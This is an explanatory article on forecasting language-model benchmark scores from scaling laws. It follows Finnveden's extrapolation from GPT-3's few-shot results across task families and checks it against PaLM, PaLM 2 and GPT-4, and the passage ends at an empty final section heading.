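# Forecasting benchmark accuracy from scaling laws, and how well the forecasts hold across task types

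## From training loss to a forecast of benchmark accuracy

A language model is a program that predicts text, and developers test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Forecasting benchmark accuracy means estimating a large model's score before training it, using the scores of smaller models. For example, a developer might train several small models with the same recipe, find that the best one answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and want to predict the score of a model with 100 times the compute.

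Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and the formulas for that curve are called scaling laws. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast, mostly because it is difficult to translate prediction error into a score.

### Loss, compute and few-shot tests

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 1.39 if it was a quarter. The loss is the average penalty over text held out from training, and lower is better.

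Training loss falls mainly as the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, increase. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Increasing either N or D takes more compute. Passing one token through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, or FLOP. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

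GPT-3 also made few-shot testing common. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a prompt with solved examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, followed by one unsolved case to complete. The model's parameters do not change during the test. Few-shot accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. The team tested eight models this way, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and Lukas Finnveden used their scores in an early attempt at extrapolation, his 2020 essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.

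A trend in accuracy is always measured under one test format, and the format can matter as much as the test's content. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, adding solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by a constant factor always multiplies the output by another constant factor. Loss was proportional to N^(-0.076) when model size N was the only limit, to D^(-0.095) when dataset size D was the only limit, and to C^(-0.050) when compute C was the limit and was allocated well. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the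 loss by about 0.95, and a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 0.79. The compute trend held across eight factors of ten, and Brown and colleagues extended it by two more with only slight deviation.

The Kaplan team also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice, concluding from more than 400 training runs that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training and is usually lowered as a run proceeds. Kaplan's team had used the same learning rate schedule for every run length, which made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it is. Many of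 the Kaplan team's models were also very small.

Hoffmann's team tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla predicted text better and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

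Their formula for the loss, now usually called the Chinchilla law, has three terms:

L = 1.69 + 406.4·N^(-0.34) + 410.7·D^(-0.28)

The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The N term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the D term is the added loss from training it on finite data. Their sum is the reducible loss.

Google's PaLM, for example, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, as Finnveden reports in the 2022 follow-up *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. The N term is 0.04 and the D term is 0.19, so the reducible loss is about 0.23. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold would take 100 times the compute and shrink the terms to 0.02 and 0.10. The reducible loss would roughly halve, to about 0.12, while the total loss would fall only from 1.92 to 1.81.

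Loss depends on how compute is divided between model size and training data, as well as on total compute. PaLM was trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla on 20. By the same formula, a 145-billion-parameter model trained on 2.9 trillion tokens would use as much compute as PaLM and reach a reducible loss of 0.20. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. These models are also off the compute-optimal curve, but in the opposite direction from PaLM.

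Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula's constants. They found that the published exponents were rounded too coarsely and that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their version is 1.82 + 482·N^(-0.3478) + 2085·D^(-0.3658). For PaLM it gives a total loss of 1.95, close to the original 1.92, but a reducible loss of only 0.13 instead of 0.23. Reducible loss, unlike total loss, can't be measured without a fit, so anyone who plots accuracy against it has to use the same fit throughout.

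Even the loss forecast gets less accurate the further it extrapolates. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when the Chinchilla formula was fitted to smaller runs, its error in predicting the losses of larger held-out runs grew with the gap in compute.

### Why a loss forecast is not yet an accuracy forecast

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, most of it unrelated to any given benchmark. Accuracy depends on a few tokens in each of a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and it counts each answer as right or wrong. On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the correct option more probability than before and still prefer a wrong one. It can also start to prefer the correct option on many questions at about the same time. In the PaLM example, a fall in loss from 1.92 to 1.81 means that the model's typical (geometric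 mean) probability for the true next token rises from about 15% to about 16%. A forecaster cannot tell from those two losses whether a score on an arithmetic test will rise by two points or by fifty.

The link can also fail in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On others, as loss improved, accuracy fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, or showed no trend that anyone could extrapolate. The choice of text for measuring loss could also change which training corpus looked better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one corpus seemed to give better accuracy at a given loss when the team measured loss on web text, but another did when they used program code.

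Forecasters predict accuracy from compute in one of two ways. A direct forecast fits a curve to accuracy as a function of compute and extends it. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fit the power law -log Q = A·C^(-α), where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, Q approaches 1 along an S-shaped curve.

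A two-step forecast first predicts a loss, then converts it to accuracy. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) fit a Chinchilla-type formula that predicts task loss from N and D. Task loss is the penalty on the text of the correct answer, divided by the text's length in bytes. They then fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that converts task loss to accuracy. Finnveden's forecasts also used a loss, but the general one on ordinary text. As Finnveden acknowledges, this also requires assuming that a small model trained on a lot of data and a large model trained on less do equally well on tasks if their losses are equal.

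Predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, has some advantages over predicting accuracy directly from compute. Loss keeps falling while accuracy is still at the level of guessing, so even weak models provide some information for the forecast. The two-step method also handles models with different ratios of tokens to parameters, which a curve in compute alone cannot tell apart. Partly trained models can also serve as data for the second step. Bhagia et al. got about 1,400 data points this way from 16 training runs.

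The drawback is that an error in the first step carries into the second, where it is sometimes greatly enlarged. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a case in which the target model sat near the steepest part of the sigmoid, where small errors in loss turned into large errors in accuracy. In an invented example, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% along a sigmoid while the loss falls by 0.2. An error of 0.01 in the loss then moves the forecast by about 5.5 points in the middle of the rise, but by only 2 points near the top.

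Published comparisons disagree on whether one-step or two-step forecasts are more accurate. Bhagia's team had average errors of about 4 points with two steps and more than 30 with one. Krajewski's team had an average error of 1.5 points with the one-step direct power law and more than 4 with two steps. These results can both be correct because the set-ups differ so much. Krajewski's larger models used at most 6.7 times the compute of the runs behind the fit, and the comparison kept tokens per parameter fixed. Bhagia's targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small model, with far more tokens per parameter. The two teams also used different one-step formulas.

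### Normalised accuracy

Raw scores on different tests are hard to compare. A score of 25% is pure guessing on a four-option test and a real achievement on a test with open answers. Forecasters therefore often rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable score as 1:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy - guessing) / (maximum - guessing)

If a model scores 55% on a four-option test and the best achievable score is 95%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, its normalised accuracy is (55 - 25) / (95 - 25), or 0.43. If the maximum were 100%, it would be 0.40.

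The maximum is chosen by judgement, and the choice matters little for weak models but a good deal for strong ones. A model at 90% has a normalised accuracy of 0.93 under the first assumption and 0.87 under the second. Finnveden generally set the maximum about 5% above reported human performance, but more or less guessed it for translation. Krajewski's team set it at 1 in their main analysis, and estimated the guessing level on multiple-choice tests by averaging the scores of ten tiny models.

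### Three curves through the same two points

Suppose a model trained with 10^22 FLOP has a normalised accuracy of 40%, and one trained with 10^23 FLOP has 50%. These figures are invented, but any forecaster has to do this arithmetic.

The simplest choice is to fit accuracy as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. On this line, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, so 100 times the compute raises it from 50% to 70%. But a straight line has no upper limit, and this one passes 100% just beyond 10^28 FLOP.

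A sigmoid between 0% and 100% levels off as accuracy approaches 100%. It becomes a straight line when the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, are plotted against the logarithm of compute. The log-odds are -0.405 at 10^22 FLOP, where accuracy is 40%, and 0 at 10^23 FLOP, where it is 50%, so they rise by 0.405 with every factor of ten. At 10^25 FLOP they reach 0.81, which corresponds to 69% accuracy. Krajewski's power law, fitted to the same two points, gives 67%.

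| Training compute (FLOP) | Straight line | Sigmoid | Power law in log accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| 10^25 | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| 10^26 | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 10^27 | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Orders of magnitude from 10^23 to 90% | 4 | 5.4 | 6.7 |

The choice of curve therefore hardly affects the forecast of accuracy at 100 times the compute here, but it greatly affects the forecast of when a model will reach 90%. The sigmoid reaches 90% at about 26 times as much compute as the line, and the power law at more than 500 times as much. More flexible curves, such as broken power laws, whose slope can change along the way, have more constants to fit and so need more data.

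For forecasts close to the data, measurement noise can be a larger problem than the choice of curve. If the second model had scored 51% instead of 50%, the line would give 73% at 10^25, because the extra point raises both the starting level and the slope. On a test of 500 open-answer questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone, which grows to almost 7 points in the forecast at 100 times the compute. More models and longer tests reduce that error, but they help less in choosing among the three curves, which look alike in the middle of the range. Finnveden fitted both lines and sigmoids because noisy scores make it hard to tell where an S-curve will bend until many of the points lie past the bend.

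## The 2020 extrapolation from GPT-3 across eleven task families

Brown's team reported few-shot scores for eight models on dozens of benchmarks but did not project them to larger models. Lukas Finnveden made those projections in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He wanted to know how much more compute a model of the same kind would need to get nearly every answer right, partly as evidence about when AI could do economically useful work.

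### Why loss is on the horizontal axis

The obvious plot would put accuracy against model size. Finnveden avoided it because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 1.7 for the largest. By the Kaplan team's scaling law, which he used throughout, the first figure is very wasteful. A rough calculation from that law suggests that a model twice the size of the smallest one could have reached the same loss with about 3 billion tokens and a fiftieth of the compute, while the largest model had roughly the right amount of data. The small models therefore did better for their size than efficiently trained small models would, and a line through accuracy against size comes out too flat. (A plot against the compute actually spent has the opposite fault. The small models sit too far to the right, and the line comes out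 too steep.)

So he plotted accuracy against loss on held-out text, which he read for each model from a graph in the GPT-3 paper. The fourth model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a loss of about 2.2. He used the logarithm of the loss because power laws are straight lines on logarithmic scales, so he could relabel the same axis in parameters, tokens or compute.

He then normalised the scores between a guessing level and a maximum. The guessing level was the score from either answering at random or always giving the most common answer. The maximum was human performance plus about 5%, except in translation, where he guessed a BLEU score of 55. BLEU measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one.

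Finally, Finnveden chose to average the benchmarks within each of the paper's eleven families and then across families. OpenAI's summary graph had averaged all the benchmarks together, and its curve turned up sharply at the largest model. Much of that upturn came from arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks when the typical family had four or five, and whose scores all rose sharply at about the same point. Averaging by family removed most of the upturn. Finnveden acknowledged that this method oddly gives SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tests, the same weight as one set of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

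### From loss to compute

To say what a given loss would cost, Finnveden needed a law connecting it to N parameters and D tokens. He used one from Kaplan and colleagues, which *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) gives in this form:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the exponents α_N and α_D are about 0.076 and 0.103. For each loss, he looked for the number of parameters N and tokens D that reach it with the least compute, taking compute as 6 × N × D. Compute is lowest when the tokens grow as the 0.74 power of the parameters. Cutting the loss by 10% then takes about 4 times the parameters and 2.8 times the tokens, or about 11 times the compute.

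Finnveden did not trust the Kaplan team's simpler law, which uses compute alone, at large scales because it eventually contradicts the other law. Under the simpler law, the number of training tokens grows very slowly. At around a trillion parameters, it starts to predict losses that, according to the other law, would need more data than the compute budget could process even once. The best explanation he knew of was that larger models learn more from each token and so need fewer passes over the data. That reduction has to stop when they need only one pass, so he assumed a single pass from that point on.

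The conversion is rough. It estimates that reaching GPT-3's loss takes about a sixth of the compute OpenAI used, and Finnveden attributed the gap to GPT-3 being small enough to need several passes. A second set of constants, from elsewhere in the Kaplan paper, raised his compute estimates by a factor of two to five, which he called a lower bound on the uncertainty. He later redrew the graph with newer scaling laws.

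### Most families rose together

Finnveden was surprised by how alike most families looked. They started at similar levels, rose roughly in a straight line and ended at similar levels. The table gives few-shot scores from Brown and colleagues for some of the tests behind those averages. The scores are percentages, except that translation is in BLEU and CoQA is in F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

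| Family and test | Guessing | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion: HellaSwag | 25 | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Pronouns: Winogrande | 50 | 51.3 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| Question answering: TriviaQA | 0 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Reading: CoQA | 0 | 31.1 | 66.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Reading: RACE-h | 25 | 34.3 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.8 |
| Common sense: PIQA | 50 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
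| Translation: French to English | 0 | 5.0 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| SAT analogies | 20 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Scrambling: remove inserted symbols | 0 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Scrambling: reversed words | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the sensible ending to a short scene. In TriviaQA it recalls a fact from memory, and in Winogrande it identifies the person or thing that a pronoun refers to. With a maximum of 100%, the normalised score rises from 0.11 to 0.72 on HellaSwag and from 0.07 to 0.71 on TriviaQA. With Finnveden's maximum of 55, French-to-English translation rises from 0.09 to 0.71. Finnveden pointed out that the resemblance is partly a selection effect, because researchers keep benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the models of the time.

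Individual tests differ from one another more than the families do. More than half of the gain in French-to-English translation came between the two smallest models. Scores on RACE-h, a set of reading questions from school exams, rose by only 12.5 points while model size grew 1,400-fold. The SuperGLUE average climbed fairly steadily from 50.2% to 73.2%, but scores on some of its tests barely improved or improved only in the largest models. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, guessing gives about 50%. The six smallest models scored between 47% and 56%, and the two largest scored 60.6% and 72.9%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, no model scored above 55.3%. Finnveden's list of exceptions would probably have been longer if he had plotted individual tests.

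ANLI was the family where accuracy barely improved with model size. Its makers built it in three rounds. In each round, they trained a model on the questions from the earlier rounds, then paid people to write new questions that the model got wrong. Each question asks whether a statement agrees with a passage, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets a third right. The largest GPT-3 model scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, and the seven smaller models stayed within about three points of chance. Finnveden thought the largest model's result might be the start of an S-curve and declined to extrapolate from it.

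### Arithmetic and scrambled words

The arithmetic tests used problems such as 9923 plus 617, with 50 solved examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the whole number was right, which may partly explain why accuracy rose so suddenly.

| Few-shot accuracy (%) | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
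| 2-digit subtraction | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 13.6 | 52.4 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.9 |
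| 2-digit multiplication | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |

Average accuracy across the ten arithmetic tests was 4% at 6.7 billion parameters, 14% at 13 billion and 50% at 175 billion. A forecaster with results from only the six smallest models, up to 6.7 billion parameters, would have had almost no trend to extrapolate.

It is harder to tell how steep the climb was. The largest model is 13 times the size of the second largest, while each of the others is only two or three times the size of the one before. On three-digit addition, almost the whole rise falls in that last gap, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether it was gradual or sudden. The two-digit case is clearer, since accuracy rose from 11.9% to 55.5% when the model only doubled in size. Accuracy also depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% on two-digit addition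 with one example, 55.5% with 50, and 15.4% with none.

Word scrambling fits Finnveden's description less well. He wrote that performance on scrambling and arithmetic did not improve at all at first and then improved very fast. That is roughly true of removing symbols inserted between letters, where accuracy rose from 27.3% to 67.2% between the two largest models. But accuracy at unscrambling words with rotated letters rose at almost every step, from 4.6% to 37.9%, and no model learned to reverse a word. Brown's team described the scrambling scores as growing smoothly with model size.

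Finnveden attributed the jumps to the narrowness of these tasks. Each has a trick, and a model that starts to learn the trick can soon apply it reliably. If so, scaling might still bring surprises on other narrow tasks, but a surprise across a wide range of tasks at once is less likely, and he lowered his estimate of that chance.

The arithmetic scores only partly support this. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit sums but 9.3% on five-digit ones, so it had not learned the general method of carrying digits, which works for numbers of any length. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models' arithmetic accuracy is highly correlated with how often the numbers in the question appear in text, which seems more consistent with learning many separate cases than with learning one method.

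A reader of the essay proposed that the cause was instead the way models split text into tokens. A token often covers several digits or most of a word, so the model has to work out which characters it contains before adding numbers or unscrambling words. The reader predicted that if models saw one digit or letter at a time, the curves would be much smoother and far smaller models would match GPT-3. Brown's team had also noted that unscrambling words requires a model to break tokens into smaller parts.

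The evidence for this is mixed. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes fine-tuning GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, on arithmetic. The model learned addition and subtraction well when the numbers were split into digits, but without splitting it did very poorly on four- and five-digit numbers. It failed to learn multiplication either way. GPT-3, given the split numbers in a few-shot prompt with no further training, did worse than in the original GPT-3 paper. So splitting numbers helps a model that can train on the new format, but the experiments do not show how training on single digits from the start would change the few-shot curve.

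### The forecast

Finnveden fitted straight lines to eight of the families, leaving out arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI because their trends were clearly not linear. He fitted sigmoids with a midpoint at 50% to every family except ANLI. He thought the lines would be too optimistic above 90%, since progress usually slows near the top. The sigmoids were his median guess, but he suspected they were somewhat pessimistic because they bend soon after the last data point, and the data showed no sign of bending.

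From these curves he concluded that near-optimal scores were at least about three orders of magnitude of compute away. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase in compute were enough, but he thought a second hundredfold increase might be. He thought it more likely than not that models would reach near-optimal scores after an increase of five to six orders of magnitude. At the price he used, 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, three orders of magnitude would cost about $1 billion, and five to six would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He thought better algorithms, partly offset by bottlenecks such as data, might cut the cost tenfold, and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years might cut it tenfold again.

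Finnveden converted a thousandfold increase in compute to about 53 times GPT-3's parameters and 19 times its tokens, and a hundred-thousandfold increase to some 130 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. He put Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, at a little over a trillion tokens. He thought developers could get at least ten times as much from books, more of the web, video or private data such as email, but that worse data might make training up to ten times as expensive. He has since checked the forecast against larger models, beginning in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*.

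### How much eight models can support

Finnveden was happy to assume that models with equal loss are equally skilled at the tasks, which he called the crucial assumption. He expected deviations on single benchmarks to average out. GPT-3's scores cannot test this assumption because all eight models were trained on the same number of tokens. The larger models therefore always have lower loss, and the same scores fit both a trend in loss and a trend in size. The forecast also extends far beyond the range of these models. A model with 130 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would see about 0.3 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,400 for the smallest GPT-3 model.

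The loss may also have less room to fall than the extrapolation assumes. The Kaplan formula has no floor, and it predicts that a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 40%. Under the Chinchilla law, which does have a floor, PaLM's loss could never fall by more than about 12%. The two figures are for losses on different text, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Finnveden anticipated the problem and expected benchmark scores to keep improving with compute much as before, even if the loss began to level off. That may be right, but it is an additional assumption, and it makes the forecast depend on compute instead of total loss.

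Finnveden's guessed maxima matter most for the task families already closest to them. In French-to-English translation, the last two models scored 36.6 and 39.2. A sigmoid through those two points reaches 90% of the maximum after almost six more steps of the same length along the loss axis if the maximum is 55, but after less than one if it is 45. This fit is cruder than Finnveden's, which used all eight models, but it shows how sensitive the forecast is to the chosen maximum. Existing systems were little help in choosing one, because GPT-3 had already beaten the best earlier result that Brown's team listed for that language pair, which was 35.0.

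All eight models also came from one developer, with one architecture and one mixture of training text. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* notes that researchers usually hold these factors fixed when studying scaling laws, and that the fitted constants may change if the factors do. The GPT-3 series is good evidence about a larger GPT-3, but it doesn't show how far, for example, a different mixture of text would move the arithmetic curve. Results on single tests were noisy even within the series. LAMBADA accuracy fell from 63.2% to 57.0% between the third and fourth models, then rose to 78.1% at the fifth.

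### Label noise and “human-level” scores

An NLP researcher who commented on the essay accepted the curves but disputed what the top of them means. Human scores on benchmarks such as SuperGLUE fall short of 100% largely because the questions are ambiguous or the instructions loose. Without context, people interpret hard cases differently and disagree about the labels. The disagreement then looks like random noise, and a model that picks any plausible label is hard to tell from a person. The researcher therefore wanted to treat the human score as a noise ceiling, above which the dataset can't separate a good model from a better one. A fine-tuned T5 model was already at about human level on SuperGLUE, and nobody thought it could replace people at language work.

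The objection also applies to the normalisation, which sets the maximum 5% above the human score. If disagreement over labels limits scores, models may not be able to reach that maximum, and the curves would flatten earlier than Finnveden's sigmoids.

The researcher suggested two better measures. One is to make small changes to questions and see whether the model's answers change as they should. The other is to have people search for questions that the model gets wrong but humans agree on. ANLI is close to the second, but its questions had fooled other models, not GPT-3. The researcher thought that even GPT-3's small rise on ANLI might disappear if people wrote questions to fool GPT-3 itself.

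Finnveden agreed that beating humans on every question anyone could devise would be much harder, but he did not think this mattered much in practice. He argued that humans and models are built so differently that by the time models are better at everything, they will be far better at most things, and he cared more about when they would become better at most things. He also argued that benchmarks select for difficult and ambiguous cases, so 90% on most of them should correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use.

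The researcher disagreed with that last step, arguing that people adopt benchmarks because they are convenient and leave room for measurable progress. Models with high scores on earlier tests of inference had proved inconsistent on easy examples within minutes of someone playing with them. Finnveden replied that a few-shot model has less opportunity to exploit a dataset's quirks because it sees so few examples. He granted that nobody would automate a job by describing it to a very powerful model and adding ten examples. But he would still change his mind about how fast the field was moving if he learned that dozens of benchmarks would reach near-optimal scores in 2022 rather than 2032.

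## Forecasts compared with models trained later

Finnveden first tested his curves in April 2022, when Google published benchmark scores for PaLM, and he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 a year later. OpenAI and Meta have also reported how closely they forecast the scores of their own largest models. Finnveden published his original forecast well before any of these models came out, but he had to estimate their losses as an outsider. OpenAI and Meta had full access to their own models, but they published their forecasts only alongside the results, so readers can't tell how many other forecasts they made.

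### PaLM on the GPT-3 curves

Finnveden fitted the sigmoids to GPT-3's scores alone. PaLM took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Google did not report a loss for PaLM, so he used the Kaplan law to calculate one from its parameters and tokens, and plotted its scores at that loss. Google had split PaLM's compute between parameters and tokens much as that law recommends, so PaLM was close to the bigger GPT-3 he had tried to forecast.

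*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* compares PaLM's scores with the forecast curves and finds that the results differ by task family. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, on it for common-sense and reading tests, and below it on sentence completion, pronoun tests and question answering. It also gained a lot on ANLI, where GPT-3 had barely beaten guessing, which Finnveden thought unsurprising for a test near the start of an S-curve. The average across families was right on trend, but he gave this little importance because the families were weighted arbitrarily.

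His comments cover seven of the eleven families, but not arithmetic or word scrambling. The comparison with PaLM therefore tested the forecast mostly on tasks that had already improved steadily in GPT-3, and the extrapolation was fairly short. Even so, the forecast was too optimistic for question answering.

The plot may understate PaLM's performance relative to the trend, because it places PaLM at exactly the loss the scaling law predicts. GPT-3's measured loss was slightly worse than predicted. If PaLM's was too, its scores should be plotted at a higher loss, where the forecast scores are lower.

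Better training methods have the opposite effect. The curves describe what a larger GPT-3 would score with the methods of 2020, and PaLM came two years later, with improvements that its developers described. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden had written that he would not be surprised if methods became 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years. At that rate, two years would make each FLOP worth 2.5 to 6 times as much, so PaLM, with eight times GPT-3's compute, should have scored like a GPT-3 successor with 20 to 50 times the compute. Once he allowed for this, Finnveden thought PaLM looked more like a result below the trend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) statistically separates the effects of better algorithms and more compute. By its estimates, algorithms improved rapidly, but growth in compute contributed more to the gains in language modelling.

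### Replacing Kaplan's law with Chinchilla's

Under the Chinchilla law, an 84-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would match PaLM's reducible loss with about a third of the compute. If equal losses mean equal scores, then every score on Finnveden's curves should require less compute than his original axis showed. The saving should also grow with scale, because the difference between the two laws' recommendations increases.

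The reduction in compute was hard to estimate. One reader of the 2022 update overlaid the published loss curves and estimated that 10^25 FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10^27. Finnveden doubted this because his forecast already assumed faster data growth than the version of Kaplan's law that the reader used, so it needed a smaller correction. The Kaplan and Chinchilla losses were also measured on different text, tokenized differently, so their values were not directly comparable.

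In 2023 he found a way to convert between them. For each GPT-3 model, he took the measured loss and calculated the minimum number of parameters and tokens a model would need to reach it under Kaplan's law. He then put those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula. Using the models' actual token counts would have been simpler, but it would probably have made the small models look better than they were, because their training settings kept them from making full use of their data. The choice changes the equivalent compute by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself.

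With the new axis, Finnveden predicted faster progress even before he added any new scores. Using the curves fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM, he estimated that reaching 90% average performance would take about one order of magnitude more compute, and reaching 95% about three. The forecast therefore depends heavily on what counts as "near-optimal".

### PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Google did not disclose the size of PaLM 2. CNBC reported leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which would mean 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Finnveden considered anything between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of efficiently used compute plausible. PaLM 2's average was slightly above the trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end. The pattern across task families was about the same as for PaLM. He suspected this was partly because GPT-3's many data points still dominated the fit and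 because PaLM 2 resembled PaLM. Google had published scores with one solved example in the prompt, so he also refitted the curves to one-example scores.

He had even less information about GPT-4. OpenAI did not disclose its size or training compute, so he used the research group Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also covers only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had been tracking. In the table, the GPT-3 scores come from Brown and colleagues. Results for DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, are F1 scores.

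| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.5 | 96.3 | Above |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 79.3 | 95.3 | As expected |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 77.7 | 87.5 | Below |
| DROP (reading) | 36.5 | 80.9 | Below |

The DROP score more than doubled but still fell short of its forecast, while the HellaSwag score rose 16 points, as forecast. The HellaSwag result is weak evidence for the forecast because most plausible curves would have been close to the ceiling by then. The average across the four benchmarks was on trend. Finnveden had expected slightly better results because of improved algorithms and fine-tuning, and concluded that GPT-4 was perhaps slightly below trend. But OpenAI ran these tests on the base model, before fine-tuning, so only the improved algorithms were a reason to expect better results.

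The PaLM 2 and GPT-4 comparisons are also less strict than the one with PaLM. Finnveden fitted the curves without the new models' scores, but he chose the new axis and the compute estimates after those scores had been published.

### Other public forecasts

*GPT-4 Predictions*, an essay published in February 2023, is a cleaner test because it appeared a month before GPT-4. It estimates GPT-4's compute, uses that to predict the model's loss, and converts the loss to an MMLU score with a straight line fitted to earlier models. The forecast was 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. The forecast implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave, though the seven-point error is small relative to the gain of more than 40 points over GPT-3.

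Much of the error may have come from the first step, estimating GPT-4's training compute. The essay put it at 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch's later estimate. By the Chinchilla formula, four times the compute would lower the loss of an efficiently trained model of that size by about 0.03. On the essay's line, the gap between the forecast and actual scores corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.02. An outsider with a good curve can therefore still miss by several points when the developer doesn't disclose the training compute.

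*Predictions for GPT-N* is another public extrapolation from the GPT-3 tables. Its author examined, mostly by eye, how scores on 63 benchmarks changed with model size, and warned that extending eight data points over many orders of magnitude was dangerous. A curve based only on model size would also have predicted lower scores for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but Chinchilla outperformed Gopher despite being smaller.

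### OpenAI's forecast for coding problems

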